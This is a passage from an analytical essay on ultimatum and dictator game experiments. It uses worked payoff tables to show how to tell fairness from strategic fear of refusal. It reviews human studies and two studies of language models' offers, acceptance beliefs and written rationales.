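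The proposer has to believe what it is told about the responder. The prompts that Polachek and colleagues gave to language models said that a responder who wants as much money as possible should accept any positive offer, but the proposer didn't know whether it was facing such a responder. In two published samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 considered this passage, recalled that people often refuse offers below 20 per cent, and settled on offering 5 rupees out of 20. To control what the proposer believes, the prompt would have to state the rule that this particular responder follows.

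The simplest way to guarantee the rule is to make the responder a computer program, but a fair proposer may see no reason to share with a program that has no use for money. The program should therefore decide on behalf of a person or firm that keeps the money. The responder's knowledge of the proposer matters too. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Blount in which people accepted lower offers if a computer had generated them at random. An AI proposer that expects the responder to treat it as a machine might therefore offer less for purely strategic reasons.

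### Hiding the size of the sum

If the responder doesn't know how much there is to divide, a proposer can make a selfish offer that looks fair. Suppose the proposer knows the sum is 20 but the responder believes it is 10. The selfish proposer from the earlier example expects the responder to accept an offer of 4 with probability 0.8 and an offer of 5 for certain. Offering 4 is worth 16 × 0.8 = 12.8 and offering 5 is worth 15, so it offers 5. For the proposer with β = 0.6, offering 5 would leave it 10 ahead and give it a utility of 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 9, while an even split gives it 10, so it offers 10.

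The table sets this beside the two earlier conditions and adds an agent that has merely learned to answer "5".

| Condition | Selfish proposer offers | Proposer with β = 0.6 offers | Agent that always says 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 10, no veto | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of 10, responder takes any positive amount | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of 20, responder believes it is 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An agent that always says 5 looks fair in the first two conditions and selfish in the third, so a researcher who ran only one condition would misjudge it. But an agent that always offers half of the stated sum would match the fair proposer in every condition.

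A small doubt about whether the responder will accept can change the fair prediction of 10. With β at 0.6, each extra unit offered raises the proposer's utility by only 0.2, so offering 9 is worth 9.8 and offering 10 is worth 10. If the proposer were certain that 9 would be accepted but saw a 3 per cent chance that 10 would be refused, it would offer 9. Such doubts are reasonable, because a responder who believes the sum is 10 would be surprised to be offered all of it. Andreoni and colleagues found a few responders who turned down part of very generous offers. The clear result to look for is therefore an offer well above 5.

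Several experiments confirm that people exploit hidden information. In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (Kim, Moser and Kagel, 1996), players bargained over chips that were worth different amounts of money to each side. The experiment varied whether the proposer, the responder or both knew the exchange rates. If a chip is worth three times as much to the proposer, for instance, an equal split of the chips gives the proposer three times as much money. Offers generally followed whichever idea of fairness suited the proposer. Responders were also significantly more likely to reject an unequal split of the money if the proposer knew it was unequal.

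Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, varied each side's information separately. Their 374 subjects played 30 rounds as buyers or sellers, changing partners at random. A good was worth either 70 or 90 to the buyer and cost the seller either 10 or 30. The buyer named a price, which the seller could accept or refuse. Everybody knew their own figure, and depending on the treatment, the buyer, the seller, both or neither also knew the other side's. In the last ten rounds, the buyer's gain exceeded the seller's by an average of 10 per cent of the total gain available when both sides were informed, about 20 per cent when only one was, and 25 per cent when neither was.

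Buyers who valued the good at 90 made lower offers when the seller couldn't see this, as if it were worth only 70 to them. They also said they expected uninformed sellers to accept, and the sellers did. This is good evidence of strategic reasoning, because the buyers' choices match their stated expectations. *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) likewise found that responders who knew the size of the sum received higher offers and were more likely to refuse.

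Hiding information can change the responder's standards as well as the proposer's opportunities. Sellers with high costs were more willing to accept a poor deal from a buyer who could not have known it was poor. Huang and colleagues found that neither a model of selfish players nor a simple version of Fehr and Schmidt's model predicted the changes between treatments well. The example avoids this difficulty by assuming that the responder treats the offer as if the sum were 10. In an experiment with an AI proposer, the researcher has to tell the proposer what the responder believes and that the responder will never learn the true sum. Otherwise the proposer might offer 10 in case the responder finds out.

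### Changing fallbacks and patience

A selfish player with a better fallback should demand more. Suppose the proposer in the original example receives 3 if the responder refuses, and the responder still gets nothing. Offering 5 is still worth 5. For the selfish proposer, offering 4 is now worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, so it lowers its offer to 4. For the proposer with β = 0.6, being refused is worth 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2. Offering 4 is then worth 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 4.08, which is less than 5, so it still offers half. The responder should not know about the fallback, because knowing could change which offers it accepts.

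In longer bargaining, the effect of a fallback depends on when the player receives it. Nash's solution gives a player with a fallback of 2 a share of 6 out of 10. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, questioned the common practice of applying that calculation to outside options, which a player gets only by leaving. Two equally patient players who lose little by waiting would divide 10 about evenly. Neither would leave for 2 when they can stay and get 5, so an option worth 2 doesn't change the split. A player with an option worth 6 would leave for it, and therefore gets 6 in the deal, where the conventional calculation gives 8. Binmore and colleagues reported that their strategic prediction performed well against the conventional one.

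An outside option worth less than half the sum therefore can't distinguish fair players from strategic ones, because strategic players ignore it and divide the sum evenly, as fair players would. The option should be worth more than half, and the agent being tested should hold it. With an option worth 6, a selfish agent insists on at least 6. An agent with β = 0.6 prefers 5 each to a deal of 6 and 4, and also to leaving, which would give it 6 and the other player nothing. If the other player held the option, both kinds of agent would have to offer at least 6 to reach a deal, so their offers would not distinguish them.

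Patience can separate the explanations in a similar way. Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* summarises a 1985 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton. Two players divided 100 pence. If the responder refused the first offer, the sum shrank to 25 pence and the responder made the next proposal. A selfish responder could hope for at most 24 pence in that second round, leaving the other player 1, so a selfish proposer should offer 25 pence at the start. A proposer who wants equality should offer 50.

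The most common first offer was 50 pence, and responders refused 15 per cent of the offers. When the responders became proposers in a second game, their most common offer was 25 pence. By then they had worked out what a refusal was worth. The proposers in the first game may not have done so, and their higher offers may reflect this rather than a concern for fairness. An AI agent that offers half in such a game may likewise have failed to look ahead. Letting it play the responder first is a useful check, though this could also suggest to it that hard bargaining is expected. A language model doesn't have to wait between rounds, so a prompt should state the cost of delay as a shrinking sum. Telling the model that it is "impatient" leaves it to guess how much delay should matter.

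### A known last round

In a continuing relationship, a selfish agent has a reason to share even if the other side can't veto its offer. Suppose a buyer divides 10 with the same supplier in each round. The supplier must accept its share, but it stops dealing with the buyer after any round in which it receives less than 5. Let *c* be the probability that another round is possible after each one. A selfish buyer can expect a total of 5/(1 − *c*) from always sharing equally, compared with 10 from keeping everything in the first round, so sharing equally earns more when *c* is above one half. At *c* = 0.9, it earns an expected total of 50.

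If both sides know there will be exactly ten rounds, the selfish buyer shares in the first nine and keeps the whole 10 in the last, while the buyer with β = 0.6 shares in all ten. They differ only in the final round, so averaging over all the rounds would hide most of the difference. Ending the relationship without warning wouldn't reveal the difference, because a selfish buyer who expected more rounds would still share.

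The comparison assumes that the agent understands what a last round means. The Claude models Affonso tested often cooperated in the tenth and last round of a prisoner's dilemma, and he could not rule out that they had failed to reason backwards. Giving the supplier a simple published rule, as in this example, makes that failure less likely. The agent also has to believe that what it does in the last round has no later consequences. A buyer who expects the supplier to warn other suppliers still has a strategic reason to make a fair offer.

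Repeated play also changes what responders do. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) compared an ordinary ultimatum game with one in which proposers never learned whether responders had refused. Even in the second game, responders refused many offers, which suggests that they were simply resisting unfairness. They refused even more often when proposers could see the result. Abbink and colleagues suggest that responders were also building a group reputation for toughness. A selfish proposer who expects this has good reason to offer more, so the cleanest comparison uses one-off games with no feedback.

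Every rule change in this section also relies on the assumption that an agent keeps the same preferences when the game changes. Blanco and colleagues tested this by having the same people play four games: an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and a game in which players contribute to a shared fund. They estimated each person's α and β from the first two games and used them to predict choices in the other two. The estimates predicted the group's behaviour fairly well but predicted poorly which individuals would be generous. A population of human proposers can thus appear to have stable preferences when few of its members do. A researcher studying an AI agent should therefore run all the conditions on the same model with the same settings and check whether the whole pattern fits, rather than pool many models and compare averages.

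### Ten language models in both games

Polachek and colleagues ran the ultimatum and dictator games on ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. They adapted an experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run with 916 villagers in north-east India. The models divided sums of 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 rupees, after reading that they already had either no wealth or 493 rupees. Each model received 3,000 queries, 150 for each combination of game, stake and wealth level.

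The table gives the simple mean of the shares offered at the five stakes, calculated from the paper's results. The last column lists any stake at which the model's ordering of the two games reversed.

| Model, as named in the paper | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Stake with the opposite ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 34% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 22% | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 15% | 200,000 |
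| Opus 4.1 | 19% | 3% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% | None |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 41% | 2,000 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 46% | None |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 49% | None |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 35% | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 7% | 20 |

Only the first five models in the table offered more when the responder could refuse. Polachek and colleagues call these models strategically sophisticated and say the other five fail to tell the two games apart.

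Some of the paper's labels are unreliable. Its list of model versions gives the identifier of Claude Opus 4.5 for "Opus 4.1" and that of GPT-5 for "GPT-5.1", so the results under those two labels may come from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The paper also once prints "Sonnet 5.5" for Sonnet 4.5, and the heading of its summary table reverses the comparison between the games. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

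The human proposers in India offered 24 per cent of the smallest sum and 12 per cent of 20,000 rupees. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's ultimatum offers fell steadily as the stakes rose, from 6 per cent to nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's offers rose from 9 per cent at 20 rupees to 39 per cent at 200, then fell back to 10 per cent at 200,000. Sonnet 4.5, as dictator, gave half in every query at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but an average of 20 per cent at 2,000. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts the same share at every stake, and a person who becomes more selfish as the sum grows would not return to equal splits at the largest sum, so Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reacted to the particular numbers in the prompt.

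The gap between the games also depended on the stakes. With 2,000 rupees, GPT-5.1 offered 43 per cent in the ultimatum game and gave 13 per cent as dictator, which looks like a strong response to the veto. With 200,000 rupees, the largest sum, it offered 48 per cent and gave 47 per cent, so a researcher who had used only that sum would have found almost no sign of strategy.

Most models made lower ultimatum offers when told that they already had 493 rupees, whereas wealth had no significant effect on the people in India. The estimated drop was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and 9 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was below 5 points for the others, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose offers rose by 1 point. Strategy could explain the drops, since a richer proposer can take more risk of refusal, but this explanation fits GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 badly. They reacted most to wealth,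 yet they also offered less when there was a risk of refusal.

The original ultimatum prompt opened by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Polachek and colleagues also tried a version that repeated this request near the end. The repetition raised estimated offers by 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, and by smaller amounts for four other models. GPT-5.1 hardly changed, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Sonnet 4.5 offered less. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30 per cent in all 1,500 queries. Polachek and colleagues see the effect as sensitivity to wording, since the added sentence changed neither the payoffs nor the responder's options.

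### Offering less when the other side can refuse

Polachek and colleagues interpret the reversed pattern as a sign that half of the models did not understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that overlooked the responder's veto would give the same share in the dictator and ultimatum games. GPT-4 gave almost half as dictator but offered less than a quarter on average when the responder could refuse.

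Neither selfishness nor a standard fairness preference can explain this, as long as larger offers are at least as likely to be accepted. Suppose a proposer gives 40 out of 100 as dictator. By doing so, it has shown that it likes no other division better. An offer of 20 in the ultimatum game would lead to a division that it likes no better than the one with 40, and with no greater chance of acceptance. It therefore has no reason to reduce its offer. In symbols, let *u*(*s*) be the proposer's utility from giving a share *s*, with refusal worth 0, and let *a*(*s*) be the believed chance of acceptance. If *s*\* is the share it gives as dictator, then for any smaller share *s*

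a(s) · u(s) ≤ a(s\*) · u(s\*)

provided that the proposer likes its dictator division at least as much as both sides getting nothing. The argument doesn't require a particular formula for fairness, and the beliefs can be wrong. It does require preferences that depend only on who ends up with what.

The assumption about acceptance is safe in this range. In the standard game run by Andreoni and colleagues, responders accepted about 24 per cent of offers when the offer was near 30 per cent of the sum, and 78 per cent when it was 40 per cent. They refused one of the 30 offers above half. Some people dislike being given too much, but GPT-4's average offers were between 17 and 32 per cent, far too low for that to matter.

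The prompts suggest a better explanation. Andersen and colleagues wrote their instructions to draw out low offers because they wanted to see how responders reacted to them, and Polachek and colleagues kept that language. Both of the latter's prompts say that a proposer should offer the minimum to leave with as much money as possible. The ultimatum prompt gives this advice after a long argument about what a responder should accept, while the dictator prompt gives it more briefly. If the longer argument influenced a model more, the model would offer less in the ultimatum game for reasons that had little to do with its preferences or its understanding of the veto.

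Kimi K1.5's offers fit this account. In every ultimatum query with a sum of 20 or 200 rupees, it offered 1 rupee, the smallest positive whole amount. As dictator, with the shorter advice, it gave 25 per cent of 20 rupees and 47 per cent of 200. The extra sentence about responding as a human raised its ultimatum offers by about as much as the average gap between the two games, which also suggests that wording produced the gap. Polachek and colleagues did not add that sentence to the dictator prompt, so the two games cannot be compared when it is included.

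The advice also makes the other five models harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator and often offered 1 rupee in the ultimatum game. A selfish agent that expected most responders to accept would do this, but so would an obedient agent that took the advice as an instruction. Opus 4.1 is the closest match to a selfish agent that fears refusal. It gave 3 per cent as dictator and offered 19 per cent in the ultimatum game, but its low dictator gifts could also come from obeying the advice. To isolate the effect of the veto, a researcher would have to remove the advice from both prompts and make them differ only in what happens after a refusal.

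## Asking what the agent expects and reading its reasons

If a proposer offers less once the responder loses its veto, fear of refusal was probably one reason for the higher offer. But the comparison does not show how likely the proposer thought a refusal was. Asking the proposer for that probability measures its beliefs, one of the two unknowns in Manski's argument, and leaves only its preferences to infer. Language models also write reasons for their offers, often mentioning the response they expect. Stated probabilities are fairly easy to compare with a choice, but it is much harder to tell whether a written reason influenced the choice.

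### Measuring acceptance beliefs

The researcher asks the proposer how likely the responder is to accept each possible offer. Asking only about low offers would not be enough, because the proposer has to compare all possible offers. The researcher then checks whether the proposer's choice was a best response, meaning the offer that does best given those beliefs.

Suppose an agent dividing a sum of 10 gives the probabilities in the second column below. The other columns show what each offer is worth to a selfish proposer and to proposers with two values of β, the weight that Fehr and Schmidt's formula puts on being ahead.

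| Offer | Stated chance of acceptance | Selfish | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 1.98 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 3.72 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.95 | 4.93 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 5.70 | 5.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The selfish proposer offers 3, the one with a β of 0.3 offers 4, and the one with a β of 0.6 offers 5. An offer of 3 implies a β below about 0.17, an offer of 4 a β between 0.17 and 0.37, and an offer of 5 a β above 0.37. If the agent acted on its stated beliefs and is indifferent to risk, an offer of 5 rules out selfishness here, which it did not in the earlier example with more pessimistic beliefs.

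The condition about risk matters because a selfish proposer whose utility is the square root of its payoff would offer 4 with these beliefs, and an analyst who ignored risk would infer a β of at least 0.17. A simple check is to give the agent the same choice with no second player: 7 with probability 0.85, 6 with probability 0.95, or 5 for certain. An agent that takes the certain 5 here as well may just dislike risk.

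Small errors in the stated probabilities can also change which offer is the selfish best response. If the chance that an offer of 3 is accepted were 0.81 instead of 0.85, the selfish best response would be 4. The researcher should therefore report how much expected payoff the agent gave up as well as whether it found the best response. In the table, a selfish agent that offers 4 loses 0.25, which could easily be a slip, while one that offers 5 loses 0.95.

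### When to ask, and whether to pay

Asking a proposer about its beliefs before it makes an offer may lead it to think strategically when it otherwise would not have. Asking afterwards avoids this, but the proposer may adjust its answers to justify its offer. This second risk is especially clear for a language model, because the text it reads when answering includes its own offer.

A third arrangement, impossible with people, is to give two separate copies of a language model the same description of the game, then ask one for an offer and the other only for probabilities. Neither answer can influence the other, but the researcher no longer knows which beliefs go with which offer. If a model offers 3 in half of its conversations and 5 in the other half because it imagines a different responder each time, the average beliefs of the separate copies would match neither offer. All three arrangements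 are therefore worth trying. If offers change when the belief question comes first, the question has affected the choice.

Experimenters often pay people for accurate beliefs using a scoring rule, a formula that converts a stated probability and the actual outcome into a reward or penalty. Under the quadratic rule, a person who states a probability *r* loses (1 − *r*)² if the responder accepts and *r*² if the responder refuses. If the person really believes that the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected loss is

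p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected loss is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so honest reporting is the best strategy. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to lose 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. This assumes indifference to risk, since a cautious person can narrow the gap between the two possible losses by stating a probability closer to one half.

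Bellemare and colleagues did not pay participants for stating accurate expectations, and cite two earlier studies in which payment did not significantly change the expectations people stated. They also cite Nyarko and Schotter, who found in 2002 that players' choices fitted their stated beliefs better than beliefs an analyst had inferred from past play. Another drawback of paying for accuracy is that it may draw people's attention to the other side's response and make intuitive players look strategic.

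A language model has no use for the money, and it may not follow a scoring rule in its prompt, so consistency checks are more useful. The researcher can ask some copies of the agent for the chance of acceptance and others for the chance of refusal, and see whether the two add up to 1. The answers should also change if the researcher describes a more demanding responder. The researcher can also supply the probabilities instead of asking for them. If the prompt gives the figures in the table but cuts the chance that an offer of 3 is accepted to 0.5, the expected payoff from that offer is only 3.5, and a selfish agent should offer 4 instead.

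### A Dutch experiment that measured both

Bellemare and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2004 with members of an internet panel designed to represent the Dutch population. They contacted 1,410 people, and 1,263 completed the experiment. The analysis covers 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game, and 260 proposers and 251 recipients in the dictator game.

Each pair had 1,000 points, worth 10 euros, to divide. Proposers could offer 0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 or 1,000 points. The researchers left out the equal split so that proposers had to give either more or less than half. Responders said in advance which of the eight offers they would accept. After choosing, a random half of the proposers in the ultimatum game estimated how many out of 100 people would accept each offer, and the other half estimated how many would refuse it.

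In the ultimatum game, 39 per cent of proposers offered 450 points and 53 per cent offered 550. Responders accepted 32 per cent of offers of 300 points and 93 per cent of offers of 450. Many responders refused offers that heavily favoured them, and only 55 per cent accepted an offer of everything. Proposers predicted that acceptance would fall for such generous offers, although they had had no chance to observe this. Their stated probabilities, however, generally differed substantially from the actual rates.

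The wording of the belief question also mattered. Proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked about acceptance than when asked about refusal, and the gap was smallest for offers of 450 and 550. Bellemare and colleagues therefore did not treat the answers as the beliefs people acted on. Their model assumes that the two wordings shift answers away from the true belief by equal amounts in opposite directions. It also allows optimism to be correlated with preferences, because if optimists tended to be selfish, the analysis would otherwise confuse the effect of optimism with that of selfishness.

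For preferences, they extended Fehr and Schmidt's formula with squared terms, so that the penalty for inequality could be curved. A proposer picks the offer with the highest value of

(believed chance of acceptance) × (utility if accepted) + error

where the error allows for imperfect choices. They estimated the model from the ultimatum game alone and found that being behind hurts less and less with each further point, while the penalty for being ahead is close to a straight line.

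They then used the model to predict how much a separate group of people would give as dictators, setting every chance of acceptance to 1. The model had not been fitted to any of these choices.

| Points given | Actual dictators | Predicted from ultimatum games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| 450 | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| 550 | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| 700 or more | 4.2% | 3.2% |

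A second version of the model assumed rational expectations, meaning that every proposer knew the actual acceptance rates. It predicted that 67 per cent of dictators would give nothing and that almost nobody would give 450. One likely reason is that, at the actual rates, offering 450 is also the best choice for a selfish proposer, earning an average of 512 points compared with 224 for an offer of 300. The second version could therefore explain many near-equal offers as selfish, and it predicted selfish choices in the dictator game too.

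The model predicted well for the population as a whole, but no one played both roles, so the test cannot show whether it would predict what a particular person does when the veto is removed. Identical offers can also have different motives in different groups. In simulations based on the estimates, young, highly educated men without jobs made near-equal ultimatum offers mainly because they thought lower ones would fail, and they gave less as dictators. Older, less educated men without jobs made near-equal offers because they disliked inequality.

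### Expectations against preferences

Some economists think that most of what looks like fairness in the ultimatum game comes from proposers' doubts about how the responder will behave. If so, offers should change when proposers learn that responders behave differently than they expected.

Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, describes an experiment he ran with Winter that mixed computer programs into a group of human players. The players met a new partner in each of 50 or 70 rounds, and in the main sessions nobody told them about the programs. In a session with 20 people and no programs, human proposers offered an average of 43 points out of 100 in the first ten rounds and 42 in the last ten. When seven of the responders were programs that accepted offers in the mid-twenties, the average fell from 38 to 33. When six were programs that required almost half,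 it rose from 47 to 49.

The players had no obvious reason to become less or more fair-minded over those rounds, so this is good evidence that expectations affect offers. It does not show that proposers are selfish, because in the earlier table a proposer with a β of 0.3 also reacts to changes in the chance of acceptance. The programs proposed divisions as well as responding to them, so they may also have changed what players considered a normal offer.

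*Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* (Inaba, Inoue and colleagues, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion about what drives changes in offers. In the study, 121 students in Japan divided 1,000 yen in several games, including a standard ultimatum game. In another game, a lottery replaced half of the offers and responders could not tell which, so a proposer could make a low offer without revealing bad intentions. Each student played as both proposer and responder.

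| | Standard game | Ambiguous game |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 403 yen | 355 yen |
| Lowest offer responders would accept, on average | 264 yen | 182 yen |
| Expected share of others refusing 200 yen | 45% | 31% |

Students offered less in the ambiguous game and also expected fewer refusals there, as strategic reasoning predicts. If lower offers came from lower expectations of refusal, the students whose expectations fell most should have cut their offers most. But when Inaba and colleagues compared the two changes across individual students, the correlation was only 0.01. They concluded that ambiguity had weakened the students' drive to be generous, and had not simply made them more confident of acceptance.

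That conclusion is less secure than the tiny correlation suggests. If everybody's expectations had fallen by the same amount, that could have caused the whole drop in offers without producing any correlation. The students also reported their expectations only for an offer of 200 yen, in steps of 10 percentage points, while most were probably choosing among offers of 300 to 500 yen. Inaba and colleagues acknowledge that they did not pay for accurate expectations and that everybody played the games in the same order. Within the standard game, students who expected more refusals did offer more, with a correlation of 0.38.

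Andreoni and Blanchard (2006), in *Testing subgame perfection apart from fairness in ultimatum games*, tried to measure how much responders still demand when fairness has no role. In their tournament version, each player's pay depended only on rank among the players in the same role. The total paid to each role was fixed, so accepting a low offer could not leave a responder poorer relative to the proposers. The 120 participants made one decision a day for ten days, some of them in ordinary versions of the game. By the last round, responders in the tournament demanded about 10 per cent of the sum on average, half as much as in the other versions.

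Andreoni and Blanchard attribute about half of the demands above the minimum to fairness and the rest to players who had not yet learned the logic of the game. A proposer who expected some refusals in the tournament would have been right, even though fairness gave responders no reason to refuse. An AI responder that reasons badly may also refuse for reasons other than fairness, so a proposer that fears refusal doesn't necessarily think the responder cares about fairness.

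Researchers can also measure preferences before bargaining begins. Carpenter (2003) had participants choose between final divisions of money, then used their choices to classify them as competitive, egoistic, cooperative or altruistic. With a language model, the researcher could measure preferences, beliefs and offers in separate conversations and check whether the preferences and beliefs predict the offers. In talks over several issues, the researcher would also need to ask what the agent thinks the other side wants.

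### Six language models and their offers

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, February 2026) reports offers, acceptance thresholds and written reasons from six models for sums of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. Either side could be a human or an AI. When the proposer was human, the model advised that person; otherwise it played for itself. Araujo and Uhlig planned 50 repetitions of each combination of sum and player types, each in a new conversation. That would give at most 800 offers per model, but some models have up to 1,600, apparently because the data include earlier runs with 100 repetitions.

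In separate conversations, the models also played the responder and stated the lowest share they would accept. The table gives the averages and the estimated percentage-point change in the offer when the sum becomes ten times larger.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | None detected |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | +5.7 |
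| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | −9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | −13.2 |

All six models offered more than the minimum they would have accepted themselves. Two offered well over half, which human proposers almost never do. Most of the six are fairly small models that run on a laptop, so larger or newer ones may behave differently.

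The averages hide large differences between situations. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 90 per cent when it played for itself against another AI, but about 72 percentage points less when it advised a person. Its average of 44 per cent therefore looks like a human's only because it combines extremes. When the responder was human, DeepSeek's model offered 27 points more on average and Gemma offered 24 points less. A regression on the stakes and both players' identities explained at least 84 per cent of the variation in offers for four of the models, but only 29 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 14 per cent for Mistral.

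This regularity makes pure carelessness unlikely for those four models, but a misunderstanding can be regular too. The prompts described the whole sum as money "to distribute" between the two players, while the answer form used "distribute" for the other player's share alone. A model that put the whole sum under "distribute" and zero under "keep" would have passed the check that the two figures add up. Some of the apparent altruism, including the near-total gifts of Llama 3.3 70B, could come from this misunderstanding. Asking how much each player receives would be clearer.

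### Generosity as insurance against refusal

The models had to write a rationale before giving their figures, and Araujo and Uhlig sorted these rationales into three broad types. In the first, models used backward induction and recommended the smallest possible offer. GPT-5 mini, for instance, argued that a rational responder would accept anything positive, so offering 1 per cent would maximise the return. In the second, models appealed to fairness. In the third, models justified very generous offers, mostly as a way to avoid refusal. They often argued that a proposer who doesn't know the responder's threshold should offer more to be safe.

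The arithmetic often doesn't support this apparently strategic reasoning. In one conversation, Mistral advised a person with 10 dollars to keep 1 and offer 9 to an AI, to maximize the chance of a payoff above zero. Keeping 1 dollar for certain earns more on average than offering an even split only if the responder would accept the even split less than 20 per cent of the time. Mistral's own average threshold as a responder was 47 per cent of the sum, so the advice was a poor way to earn money unless Mistral expected other AIs to be far more demanding than itself. The advice makes sense if the aim is to avoid getting nothing, however much that lowers average earnings.

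Asking Mistral how likely it thinks different offers are to be accepted would help show whether fear of refusal explains its offer. If it gave an even split a 95 per cent chance of acceptance, that fear could not justify keeping only 1, unless it were extremely averse to risk. If it gave an even split a 10 per cent chance, the offer would be sensible given that belief, though the belief itself would be strange.

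Other rationales were too vague to support the offer that followed. DeepSeek's model once justified splitting 10 dollars equally as a way to maximise the two players' total utility. If utility is money, every accepted split gives the same total, so this reason does not favour an equal one. Agents sometimes called the game "zero-sum", although a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, or recommended tit-for-tat in a game with only one round.

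Araujo and Uhlig also count as a mistake the claim that an altruistic split is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. But that claim can be correct because, as Zamir points out, any division can be a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game if the responder's strategy is to refuse any lower offer. Backward induction rules out most of these equilibria because a selfish responder would not carry out the threat to refuse.

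### What the forgone payoff measures

Araujo and Uhlig also asked whether the models' offers maximised the proposer's payoff. They assumed a threshold below which the responder refuses. For human responders it was 25 per cent of the sum. For AI responders it was the average share that the same model demanded as a responder in that situation. The best possible payoff is whatever remains after offering exactly the threshold. The forgone payoff is the part of this that the proposer fails to get:

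forgone share = (best payoff − actual payoff) / best payoff

An offer below the threshold earns nothing, so it counts as a loss of 100 per cent. With a human responder, an offer of 25 per cent of the sum loses nothing, one of 50 per cent loses a third of the best payoff, and one of 24 per cent loses all of it. The measure is therefore high for both very generous and very greedy offers.

Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself against an AI, forwent 96.3 per cent of the best payoff because it gave almost everything away. GPT-5 mini, advising a person against an AI, forwent 95.9 per cent while offering less than 1 per cent of the sum. As a responder in that situation, it demanded slightly under 1 per cent on average. Its offers seem to have fallen just short of that threshold, so they counted as a total loss in the formula. Araujo and Uhlig take the forgone payoffs as a sign that the models mainly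 try to secure acceptance, but GPT-5 mini's offers in this case suggest the opposite.

The single threshold also misrepresents the risk a proposer faces. The table compares the measure with what the same offers would earn from the responders in the Dutch experiment. The last column shows how much less each offer would earn than the best offer to those responders.

| Offer | Forgone with a 25% threshold | Dutch acceptance rate | Expected payoff | Forgone with Dutch responders |
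|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 15% | 12.8% | 75% |
| 30% | 7% | 32% | 22.4% | 56% |
| 45% | 27% | 93% | 51.2% | 0% |
| 55% | 40% | 91% | 41.0% | 20% |

With a 25 per cent threshold, an offer of 30 per cent looks almost perfect and one of 45 per cent wasteful. But against the Dutch responders, 45 per cent is the best of the eight possible offers, and 30 per cent loses more than half of the attainable payoff. So a model that had correctly learned how often people refuse low offers would score badly on the measure.

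Using a model's own threshold to represent its beliefs about other AIs is more reasonable, since people seem to judge others by themselves. In the standard game run by Inaba and colleagues, students who demanded more as responders also expected more refusals from others, with a correlation of 0.71. This may not hold for a language model, so the model should be asked what it expects. Even with accurate beliefs, a high forgone payoff would be hard to interpret, because the prompts did not tell the models to maximise the proposer's payoff. A model could have failed to pursue that goal or successfully pursued a different one.

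### What a written reason can prove

A model's reasoning text may produce its offer, so that different reasoning would have led to a different offer. The text and the offer may instead both result from something else, such as a tendency to give agreeable answers. Or the model may in effect have settled on an offer before it wrote anything, and then written the text to justify it. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what led to the choice.

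Araujo and Uhlig's models wrote their rationales before their offers, so the rationales could have influenced the offers, but they could also have justified offers the models were already going to make. Araujo and Uhlig warn that rationales "do not reliably certify" that an offer came from coherent optimisation. Yet they also say the rationales confirm that the very generous offers are not errors, when the rationales show only that the models could argue for those offers.

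They also argue, partly from the rationales, that the models were not copying answers from published experiments. The rationales are weak evidence for this, because a model that learned to offer half from thousands of descriptions of the game could also have learned the reasons that usually accompany that offer. A reader could not then tell from the text whether the offer, the reasons or both came from memory.

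Researchers can treat a model's stated reason as a prediction of its behavior. A model that says it offers half to avoid refusal should offer less when the responder cannot refuse, while one that cites fairness should offer about the same. Araujo and Uhlig found that many models moved away from equal splits when the stakes or the opponent changed, but still used the language of fairness. In those cases, a reader could predict little about what the model would do next from its use of the word "fair".

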